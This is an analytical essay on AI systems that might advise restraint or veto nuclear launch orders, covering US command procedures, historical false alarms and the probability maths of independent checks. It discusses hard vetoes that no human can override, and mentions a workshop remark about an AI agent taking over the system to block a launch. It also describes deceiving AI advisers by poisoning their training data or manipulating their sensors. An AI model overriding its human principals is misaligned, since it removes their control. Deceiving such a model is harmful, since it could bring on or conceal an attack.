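# AI systems that can restrain but not launch: de-escalation advisers and vetoes in nuclear command and arms control treaties

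## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where a machine could object

Each of the nine states with nuclear weapons needs a system of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which it decides whether to use the weapons and sends the order to the crews. Most of the public argument about artificial intelligence in this area concerns a machine that starts a war or hurries people into one. A smaller group of proposals would let an AI system question a warning, advise restraint, or delay or refuse a launch order, but never begin a strike.

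Whether it makes sense to use an AI system that can restrain but not launch depends on who may stop whom and how many minutes they have to do it. Both are easiest to see in the American system because more is public about it than about any other.

### From sensor to weapon

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers may question whether an order is lawful, but the Service expects such questions to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

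A launch can begin in two ways, a distinction that Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, borrows from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Either the military wakes up the president because sensors indicate an attack, or the president wakes up the military because he wants to strike. Planners built the system around the first case, so this section follows it.

Suppose Russia fires a salvo of intercontinental missiles. American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to three command centres: the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The satellites and radars, and the centres that assess their data, are together called early warning. Duty teams give their commanders an initial estimate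 of how likely the attack is to be real. If the teams are confident, the president may hear of it only minutes after launch, especially if the country is already in a crisis.

Confirmation by ground radar takes longer. The radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts have a range of about 3,000 miles, and Knight-Boyle estimates that they first detect missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. The reason to wait for them is a practice called "dual phenomenology". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains it as using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A single fault should then not cause a false warning from both. A president under pressure may still decide before the radar data arrive.

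Meanwhile, officers convene an emergency conference on a secure line. They usually start with specialists and work up to the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and finally the president, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably bring in the president immediately. The call becomes a formal decision conference once the president wants to discuss strike options. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries those options in a briefcase called the "football". They are so simplified that one former aide compared them to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can choose one of the options, ask Strategic Command for a different one if there is time, or wait.

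If the president chooses to strike, he proves his identity with codes from a card that officials call the "biscuit". This step, called authentication, does not test whether the warning was true or the decision wise. The Pentagon centre then sends the order, as an Emergency Action Message, to missile launch centres, submarines and other commands, whose crews carry it out. If an attack destroys the fixed centres, the E-4B aircraft takes over from the Pentagon centre and the E-6B from Strategic Command's. The crew of an E-6B can also launch the silo-based Minuteman missiles themselves.

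A missile from Russia needs about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to fire before the warheads land, everything from detection to the mechanical steps of launching has to happen in that time. If radar reports a missile from Russia ten minutes into its flight, about twenty minutes remain for the rest. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service gives no separate figure for transmitting and executing the order, but notes that mechanical and administrative steps take up part of the total.

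When the president initiates a launch rather than responding to a warning of attack, leaders may have days or weeks to decide, as the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. A ten-minute delay caused by a machine's objection can wreck a response to an incoming attack, but it would barely affect a first strike planned over a week.

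Much less is public about Russia and China, and neither government publishes how long its steps take. US missiles take about as long to reach Russia as Russian missiles take to reach the United States, so Moscow also has about half an hour. Russia also has Perimeter, an automated system for retaliating if an attack kills its leaders. The United States has no equivalent. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that it is expanding its arsenal and will probably have a thousand weapons by 2030. If China keeps its promise, a machine there could block only a retaliatory order. Specialists at a workshop summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) had little public information to go on, but thought China was moving towards a more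 centralised command.

### Launch on warning and the always/never problem

Launching on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. The option exists because a leader who waits may lose missiles in their silos and, worse, the means of commanding whatever survives. But launching on warning risks responding to a false alarm, and American sensors and computers produced several during the Cold War.

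Critics want to abolish the option of launching under attack, because a president who cannot launch in haste has to wait for better information. Defenders reply that no president is obliged to use it. The president can ride out an attack and strike back with the forces that survive, and in 2022 the Biden administration confirmed that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Defenders also think it unlikely that a president and his advisers would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. This is a guess about how frightened people would behave with under ten minutes to decide, and much of the interest in machines that can restrain a launch comes from not wanting to depend on it.

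Dumbacher describes a proposal, "decide under attack", that addresses the same problem without AI. The president would choose to retaliate but order the forces to hold fire until a set later hour. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because it would weaken deterrence and allies' confidence. A machine that imposed the delay would face the same objection, and also the objection that the president had not chosen to wait.

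The dispute reflects what the field calls the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. For example, since the 1960s the United States has had permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon but also add one more thing that has to go right before a proper order takes effect.

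An AI with the power to refuse would go much further in the same direction. Its errors could be wrongful refusals, which block orders its designers meant it to allow, or missed vetoes, which allow orders they meant it to block. A permissive action link only has to establish that an order comes with the right authority, whereas the AI would have to assess the order itself, which it couldn't do by checking a code.

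### What "human in the loop" rules out

Officials answer most worries about AI and nuclear weapons with the phrase "human in the loop". Taken literally, it means a process cannot finish unless a person acts. A human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use.

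The phrase can refer to different human roles. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, reports a panel at which one general said the human would always be the president, deciding whether to use the weapon. Another general, discussing communications, said the human would make sure the transmitted data were right. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who suggested the American commitment, reads the phrase narrowly. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview, he argues that the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president, but that AI has to be used throughout the rest of the system, including early warning.

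A machine that can only block a launch keeps the promise if it means that no weapon will be launched without a human act. But if the promise means that humans alone decide, the machine breaks it by blocking a president's order. McGuire recalls that in 2021 Pentagon colleagues found it strange to imagine anyone using AI for nuclear decisions, so they presumably hadn't considered a machine that could block a launch.

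Even an AI with no formal power over a launch may weaken human control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) doubts that human control means much when leaders rely on assessments produced by AI, or when AI has left them so little time that they have no choice but to rely on them. This concern applies as much to an AI that advises restraint as to one that advises attack.

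### Power, place and owner

The proposals all aim for restraint, but they differ in what the machine may do, where it sits in the launch sequence, and who controls it.

AI systems that can restrain a launch vary in power. The weakest, a restraint adviser, gives leaders or officers reasons to doubt a warning or to de-escalate, which they are free to ignore. A stronger system could impose a delay, require another person's consent, or refuse outright. Any power beyond advice is an AI veto, meaning that the system can stop or delay a launch order that humans have given but cannot give one itself. Delays and consent requirements are soft vetoes because people can still launch eventually. A hard veto is a refusal that no human can override.

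A machine's place in the launch process determines how much time it has and what it works on. At the warning stage, it has sensor data and roughly the first ten minutes to answer the factual question of whether missiles are coming. At the decision stage, the question is political. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the system exists to bring in a president's judgement of politics at home and abroad, and he does not think AI agents can yet supply that judgement.

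A machine at the order stage, between the president and the crews, could reliably block an order only if it sat in every path the order can take. American planners built several paths so that the loss of one centre would not stop an order. A lock in the Pentagon achieves little if the crew of an E-6B, an airborne command post, can launch missiles without it. A lock on the weapon is harder to bypass, but a machine there has the least information, because in a silo or a submarine it receives only what someone sends it about the crisis.

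A state that installs its own AI veto can presumably remove it. This is tolerable if the veto is meant to guard against the state's own mistakes, but it is a serious weakness if the veto is meant to reassure a rival. A third-party AI, which neither rival controls alone, would address that weakness, but it would need access to systems that states guard more closely than almost anything else.

| Case | Power | Place | Owner |
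|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm adviser | Advise | Warning | One state |
| Crisis adviser | Advise | Decision | One state |
| Lock on launch orders | Delay, demand further consent or refuse | Order or weapon | One state |
| Automated retaliation (the opposite design) | Launch | Order | One state |
| Third-party AI | Advise or veto | Any | Both rivals, or a neutral body |
| Treaty veto | Delay or refuse | Order or weapon | Each state under mutual checks, or both together |

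In simulated crises, researchers have language models play the leaders. These simulations are evidence about what an adviser might recommend, so the table does not give them a separate row.

### AI in nuclear command in late 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, AI is used at the warning stage of this chain and little beyond it. The Federation of American Scientists workshop concluded that the United States already used rule-based AI, software that follows instructions written by people, to combine data for early warning, and was probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the country was also considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes newer projects. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to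 weed out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. Human operators still interpret the warning systems' output.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the workshop's conclusion. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since some writers count rule-based software as AI and others count it as ordinary computing. But the Federation's report also mentions narrow AI tools that American commands have used for years for early warning and signals intelligence, so his statement is more convincing about decisions and orders than about sensors.

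American officers on the panel that Trevithick covered also wanted AI to find the fastest and safest route for a launch message and to predict when equipment will need maintenance. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, hoped to use it to bring a president options within minutes rather than hours. These uses would all help an order go through, and only the work on false tracks would tend towards restraint. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although it was going ahead with using AI to defend nuclear command networks against cyberattack.

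Information about China is mostly inferred. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The two governments had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds it unclear whether either government has acted on that agreement, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still calls for agreements to turn the principle into working safeguards.

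Nobody has publicly reported an AI veto in any country. The evidence that none exists is mostly this lack of reports, and Shanahan's statement comes closest to direct support. Governments classify most of the information that would settle the matter, so a secret veto is conceivable. It would be strange in the United States, because it would give a machine a power over the president's order that no general or member of Congress has. The idea did come up at the Federation's workshop, where someone suggested during a discussion of the risks of emerging technology that an AI agent could take over the system and prevent a launch.

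## An AI that argues a missile warning is false

The mildest of these proposals, Sankaran's *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (2019), gives the machine no power over a launch. The algorithm would search for evidence that a nuclear alert was a false alarm and show it to the officers and leaders who had to respond.

Jaganath Sankaran, a public affairs scholar at the University of Texas, describes two kinds of stress on these people. The first comes from having too much information and too little time. He thinks the United States has largely dealt with it, because computers already sort the sensor data and leaders receive a finished assessment, and he expects AI to add only small gains in speed. The second is the fear of killing huge numbers of people by mistake, which a finished assessment does not relieve. The physicist Richard Garwin wrote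 that such an assessment leaves the decision-maker only to endorse what the sensors report.

Sankaran's algorithm would check an alert from "other diverse perspectives" as well as the technical one. Engineers would train it on earlier false alerts and warning-system failures to give it benchmarks for testing new alerts quickly. He doesn't say what other data it would receive or what form its argument would take.

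He took the idea of a "trusted advisor" from the RAND Corporation, which held three workshops with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) describe with unease an AI that advises on escalation in general. They thought that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military wargames better than any human, and that commanders would then rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers. Success in games would not justify that trust in a nuclear war. Some workshop participants were sure that people would never let a computer influence such decisions, while others could imagine getting used to it, and the split seemed roughly generational.

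Sankaran narrowed RAND's adviser to one question, whether a missile warning is real, and had it argue only that the warning is false. This is easier than advising on whether to escalate, which is a matter of judgement. A missile warning is either true or false, and everyone will know which within about half an hour.

### What exposed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects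 this slightly, saying that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly.

Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Its *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were detecting no attack either. Relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, so some people had doubted the warning from the start.

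Sankaran's adviser might not have spotted the error sooner. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that AI could have made things worse. He thinks an AI assigned to combine all the early-warning data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, because a realistic training tape contains, by definition, all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Only someone able to look beyond that data could recognise the warning as false, and an AI's agreement would have given leaders unwarranted confidence.

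The objection is decisive against some designs and weak against others, depending on where the AI gets its data. In 1979 the false attack entered at NORAD's computers, downstream of the satellites and radars. An AI working from the computers' output would have received data showing a complete and consistent attack, but one with its own lines to the radar sites would have found that the radar data contradicted it, as the officers did by contacting the sites. If a simulation also feeds false data into those lines, Lin's argument holds fully. The adviser then needs evidence from outside the sensor chain, which Sankaran's "diverse perspectives" could include. In 1979, a log of the tests running that night might have been enough.

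The alarms of June 1980 had a simpler cause. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reconstructs them step by step. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After another interval, the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

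Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence on the displays didn't resemble any plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

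Investigators traced the error to a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent a message formatted like a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip, which cost 46 cents according to the National Security Archive, was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so "000" missiles became "002" or "200".

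An AI could have made all three observations that exposed this error, but a few lines of ordinary code could have made them too. NORAD's repairs show that the job required little intelligence. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, gave its staff a display of what they were sending out, and added programs to check that outgoing messages matched the data. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

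The alarm that best fits Sankaran's proposal occurred in the Soviet Union in September 1983. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recounts that the Soviet warning system mistook sunlight passing through clouds for five American intercontinental missiles. This time the fault lay in the detection itself, so comparing the display with the satellite data would not have revealed the error. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and little tested, and he thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five missiles. He reported that the alarm was false. Sankaran quotes his later recollection that the satellites had reported the rockets "with the highest degree of certainty". Petrov also said that he had a gut feeling and did not want to be the one who started a third world war.

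An AI could have been given the missile count and the system's test record. Past false alerts would have helped it less, because the system was new and had produced few. Somebody would also have had to give it the assumption that a first strike would be large. That was a reasonable belief about the United States in 1983, but an adviser that applied it everywhere would dismiss a real attack with a few missiles as a false alarm.

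Sankaran's other example from 1983 complicates his case. During a NATO exercise called Able Archer, some Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and the American general Leonard Perroots advised against raising American readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", since he hadn't known how bad relations had become. Perroots gave the right advice partly because of that ignorance, and an adviser with better information might have recommended a higher alert.

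| Alarm | Where the fault lay | What exposed it | Could an AI have had this evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Warning computers | Radars and satellites detected nothing | Yes, with its own lines to the sensors |
| June 1980 | Link between command posts | Sensors detected nothing, and the displays were illogical and disagreed | Yes, but ordinary software would have been enough |
| September 1983 | Satellite detection | Too few missiles, from a new and little-tested system | Partly, if someone had told it what a first strike would look like |

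In all three cases, the useful evidence came from a source the fault hadn't affected. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests several checks an adviser could use. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches from the same place, which might have shown that sunlit clouds over a missile field didn't match. It could also check the warning against other intelligence and look for patterns of error that point to a faulty sensor. Agahi also discusses looking for such patterns, and notes that technical failures have caused several past alarms.

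The ability to collect some kinds of outside evidence could make a rival more likely to fire on a false alarm of its own. Satellite evidence that no missile crew had been preparing to launch would be a strong reason to doubt a warning. But a state that can watch for launch preparations may also be able to find its rival's mobile missiles and destroy them first. Hruby and Miller expect that ability to be destabilising, because states with small arsenals might respond by building more weapons or by planning to launch on warning.

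Hruby and Miller also describe a Russian duty officer who already does much of the job that Sankaran wants to give an algorithm. When the Russian system detects a launch, it sends leaders an automatic warning. The officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is probably an error and should go no further. An AI could supply this officer with arguments without any change to the chain of command.

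### What an independent second opinion is worth

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much an adviser could add. Suppose that one alarm in 10,000 is a real attack, and that the sensor system flags 99% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms as attacks.

Suppose that out of a million alarms, 100 are real and 999,900 are false, and the system flags 99 of the real ones and 9,999 of the false ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged alarms, or about 1%, are real. The system's warnings are nearly always wrong despite its high accuracy because real attacks are so rare.

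An AI check with the same error rates as the sensor system, but with independent errors, would answer "real" for about 98 of the 99 real attacks flagged and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. An answer of "real" would raise the chance of an attack from about 1% to about 50%. An answer of "false" would lower it to about 0.01%, the same as before the sensors flagged anything, because two equally reliable results that disagree cancel out.

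The rule behind this is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence in a real attack ÷ chance of it in a false alarm)

An independent answer of "real" has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. Suppose instead, as in Lin's objection, that the AI receives the same corrupted data as the sensor system and so always repeats its result. The AI answers "real" to every flagged alarm, whether or not an attack is under way, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the answer doesn't change the odds of an attack.

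Most real advisers would fall in between. If half of the flagged false alarms came from faults that also corrupted the AI's data, the AI would wrongly label about 5,050 of them "real" instead of 100.

| What leaders learn | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors flag the alarm | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| An independent check answers "real" | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
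| An independent check answers "false" | 1 | 9,899 | About 0.01% |
| A check on the same corrupted data answers "real" | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| A check that shares half the faults answers "real" | 98 | 5,050 | About 2% |

Shared faults weaken an answer of "real" far more than an answer of "false". If half the faults are shared, an answer of "false" still lowers the chance of an attack to about 0.02%, although the adviser gives that answer for only about half of the false alarms instead of nearly all of them. But an answer of "real" loses almost all of its value. After that answer, leaders who believed the check was independent would put the chance of an attack at 50% when it was really 2%.

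An adviser that only ever argues for restraint would still sometimes push people towards launching. If they know that it usually finds something wrong with a false alarm, they will be more likely to believe a warning when it finds nothing. No design can avoid this, because an objection can't be informative unless its absence is too. In an alarm like that of 1979, the adviser might push people towards launching for no good reason.

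The result also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. Suppose that in a severe crisis one alarm in 100 is real. A flagged alarm then has a 50% chance of being real, and an independent answer of "false" reduces this only to 1%. Those who doubted the alarm of November 1979 did so in peacetime, when an attack was less likely. It's much less obvious what a president would do with a 1% chance that warheads will land within half an hour, and the adviser is supposed to be most useful in such a crisis.

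### Training data

Sankaran wants to train the algorithm on past false alerts, and there are plenty of trivial ones. Hart and Goldwater found that from January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about odd sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. An AI could learn from these how clouds, satellites and Soviet tests usually look.

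Only four events in 1979 and 1980 were serious enough to reach the next stage, a threat assessment conference that brings in senior officers. Two were the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The third was a Soviet training launch of four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, one of which had a projected path that looked unusual. The fourth came on 3 October 1979, when a radar picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and registered it as a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military aide, to tell him of a launch off Oregon. Odom later said it had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

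Four events with four different causes are very little to learn from. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that faults in its computers or communications might produce false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

Engineers also try to remove the cause of each false alarm once they find it. After 1979 they made it impossible to run training tapes on the main system, and after 1980 they changed the test message so it no longer resembled an attack. The past alarms in the training data therefore come from the faults least likely to happen again. An algorithm could still learn general signs of error from them, such as command posts disagreeing about the number of missiles, but people already know these signs and can write them as rules. Hruby and Miller cite three specialists who expect AI in nuclear systems to rely on such rules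 because the consequences of failure are so great. However, a program that relies on rules has nothing to apply in a situation nobody wrote a rule for.

An AI has no examples of a real nuclear missile attack to learn from. Geist and Lohn suggest that simulations, wargames and exercises could partly fill the gap, and they point out that people have no experience of nuclear war either. Hruby and Miller think that physical models of rocket engines can help predict what a new missile's launch will look like. They are more cautious about simulating failures of the warning system itself, because it is hard to cover every possible failure, and they warn that simulated data can't replace large amounts of real data.

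If every "real attack" in the adviser's training data comes from a simulator, the algorithm may learn to recognise the simulator's output as an attack. The false attack of November 1979 was a simulator's output. A model trained this way could be most confident that an attack is real during the kind of false alarm Lin has in mind, unless its designers also gave it simulations labelled as false and some other way to tell the two apart.

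Messmer adds that peacetime data may not resemble data from a crisis. In a crisis, forces move, communications increase, and each side reacts to the other. An adviser trained on peacetime data could judge this activity to be more or less threatening than it is.

The adviser also does poorly on Lin's list of conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear systems. The stakes are extremely high, nobody has built a close commercial equivalent, and people have only minutes to review the result. It does have one advantage on that list, which is that it can be separate from the rest of the warning system. If it breaks down, the satellites, radars and duty officers carry on, and the state is no worse off than it was without the AI, provided that nobody has come to depend on it.

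### Deceiving the adviser

Unlike a faulty chip, a rival might try to fool the AI. Sankaran doesn't discuss deliberate deception, but it worried many of the experts at RAND's workshops. Geist and Lohn describe three methods. An attacker could hack the system to change the data going in or the answer coming out, corrupt the training data, or manipulate what the sensors pick up, which requires no access to the AI. Researchers have made an AI put images in whatever category they wanted by altering them too slightly for a human to notice. To fool a nuclear adviser in a similar way, a state might have to move its forces in a certain pattern or issue statements in a certain order. Geist and Lohn think this would be harder but possible in principle.

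An attacker would want the AI adviser to classify a real attack as a false alarm. Geist and Lohn imagine a state that believes it has found a pattern of launches that the AI will classify as safe. Even if wrong, that belief could tempt the state to strike first.

A state could also corrupt the training data openly. Geist and Lohn mention that a rival might deliberately set a false precedent through its own behaviour. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 suggest how. If a country regularly fires salvos from one area in exercises, an algorithm trained on that experience will learn to treat salvos from there as harmless, and the first minutes of an attack could then look like another exercise. People can be fooled in the same way. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the duty officers who handled the errors of June 1980 so well could have coped with a real attack that began with stray data.

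The damage from a successful deception would depend on the victim's forces. If an AI adviser wrongly called a warning false, a country that relies on submarines could still retaliate after the first warheads landed, but a country that relies on missiles in silos might not be able to. Lin argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command apart from the forces it serves, and notes that a state without silo missiles would have no need to launch them on warning. Such a state would be in less danger from a deceived adviser but would also have less need for an adviser.

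Hruby and Miller warn of the opposite deception, in which a third party might send false signals of an incoming attack as a diversion. A good adviser is valuable against this threat, because the third party would have to fake more of its sources the more independent they are. But every additional source is another place to insert false data, and the more a state trusts its adviser, the more a hacker gains by breaking into it.

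### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear states to agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, for example less than 1 in 10 million a year. Each state could then arrange its humans and machines as it liked, including any AI in its warning system, provided that the whole system's risk stayed below the limit. They think that promises to keep a human in the loop give a false sense of security, because nobody has shown that these promises bring the risk below any particular level.

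Their model is the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators at first prescribed safety features without estimating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to calculate those probabilities, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation.

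The calculation uses an event tree, a diagram that starts with one fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it stops the fault. Saltini and Pan sketch a tree for an AI that "hallucinates" a threat, or reports one that doesn't exist. Other systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may check the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false threat becomes the basis for recommending a strike. The probability of an accidental war from this fault is the probability that every safeguard fails.

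Here is such a tree with numbers. The rate of false warnings is based on NORAD's 1980 guess that false information arose two or three times a year, and the other numbers are invented. In this example, a false warning arises twice a year, and automatic checks, operators and leaders each fail to stop one in 100 of the warnings that reach them. The risk of accidental launch is 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 500,000 a year, which is twenty times the proposed ceiling. If a false-alarm adviser also misses one in 100 and leaders always heed it, the risk falls to 1 in 50 million, below the ceiling. But if the adviser's data contain the same fault that got past the earlier safeguards, the risk stays at 1 in 500,000. The calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently, which designers can easily assume in a spreadsheet without achieving it in the system.

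No state could check the result against experience. A system with a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten thousand times the ceiling, would still have about a 90% chance of going a century without an accidental launch. The estimate would have to rest on the failure rates of the system's parts, and the rates for the human parts are very uncertain. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, thinks officials blame cheap chips and wrong tapes for false alarms when the deeper problem is how they designed and run the command system. Organisational failures are much harder to model in an event tree than chip failures.

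Saltini and Pan concede much of this. They accept that the method is poorly suited to human and organisational failures, and that states may be unable to calculate the risk with any confidence. Even the lowest achievable risk might be unacceptable. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

Their ceiling also covers only half of the always/never problem. An adviser that called every alarm false would reduce the probability of accidental launch for as long as people listened to it. To rule out such an adviser, states would need a second limit, on how often an adviser may call a real attack false, and Saltini and Pan don't propose one. That rate would be even harder to estimate, because there has never been a real attack to test an adviser on.

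## AI advisers for leaders in a crisis, and whether leaders listen

Leaders in a nuclear crisis have to judge why a rival is acting as it is and what it will do next. In their 2024 article "The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making", the international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI could help. The AI they propose would complement human judgement and have no power over a launch. Unlike the false-alarm adviser, it would help leaders judge the rival's motives.

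### Seeing a crisis from the other side

The argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state takes steps to defend itself, a rival sees them as threatening and mobilises, and the mobilisation alarms the first state. In a summary for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), a policy report from an Australian research project, Holmes and Wheeler say that leaders need "security dilemma sensibility". Leaders with this sensibility are open to the possibility that the rival is acting out of fear, and recognise that their own actions may have contributed to it.

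AI would help by searching large amounts of historical and current data, without emotion, for patterns that human analysts might overlook. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press notice about the article, adds that AI could help leaders sort through a rival's possible motives, although it cannot feel fear or trust.

Holmes and Wheeler test the idea with thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, the 1983 NATO exercise. An invented version of Able Archer shows how such advice could calm a crisis. Soviet forces go on an unusual alert. Western leaders know their exercise is harmless, so they are inclined to see the alert as preparation for an attack. An AI with both the exercise timetable and the reports of Soviet movements finds that each Soviet step came a few hours after a NATO step. It suggests that the Soviets may be acting out of fear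 and identifies the part of the exercise that looks most like preparation for war. The leaders are convinced enough to cancel that part and call Moscow. Soviet leaders notice the change and believe it is sincere.

The AI only provides the explanation and perhaps suggests what to cancel. The rest depends on whether leaders believe the AI and whether the rival believes the leaders. Holmes and Wheeler accept this, and warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy. They want it to support direct communication between leaders, because trust often grows from meeting in person.

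Thought experiments about the same history can also reach the opposite conclusion. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* imagines an AI trained on the doctrines of the day and trusted to decide on a launch during the Cuban crisis, Able Archer and the false alarm of September 1983, and concludes that it might have launched. That AI decides rather than advises, but an adviser with the same training would presumably have been as willing to recommend a launch. The historical cases can't settle the question, because whoever runs the thought experiment also chooses what the imagined AI has learned.

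A real machine would have little to learn from, because engineers could mark advice right or wrong in very few past crises. A missile warning soon proves true or false, but leaders may never find out whether a rival was frightened or bluffing. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Security* that disagrees with Holmes and Wheeler, cites a related paradox from the intelligence scholar Michael Handel. When a warning leads people to prevent a threat, the threat can look imaginary afterwards. In the same way, if leaders follow advice to back off and nothing happens, nobody knows whether the advice prevented a war or there was never going to be one.

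The closest thing to a real example comes from a recent crisis between India and Pakistan. The same article mentions reports that analytic tools clarified what was happening at Pakistani military bases, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. This is encouraging, but the tools helped show what forces were doing, while Holmes and Wheeler want help with the harder problem of understanding why.

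### The same forecast can support an attack

Other proposals would use AI to predict how a rival would react to each option a leader is considering, including strikes. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI, including large language models, to understand how conflicts escalate. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI will matter most in nuclear strategy by helping people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining.

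A tool of this kind does much the same job as the adviser Holmes and Wheeler describe, since both have to predict how the rival sees the situation. They differ in how a leader uses them. A leader who asks which option is least likely to end in nuclear war will probably get an argument for restraint, but one who asks which strike the rival is least likely to respond to can use the same forecasts to choose a target.

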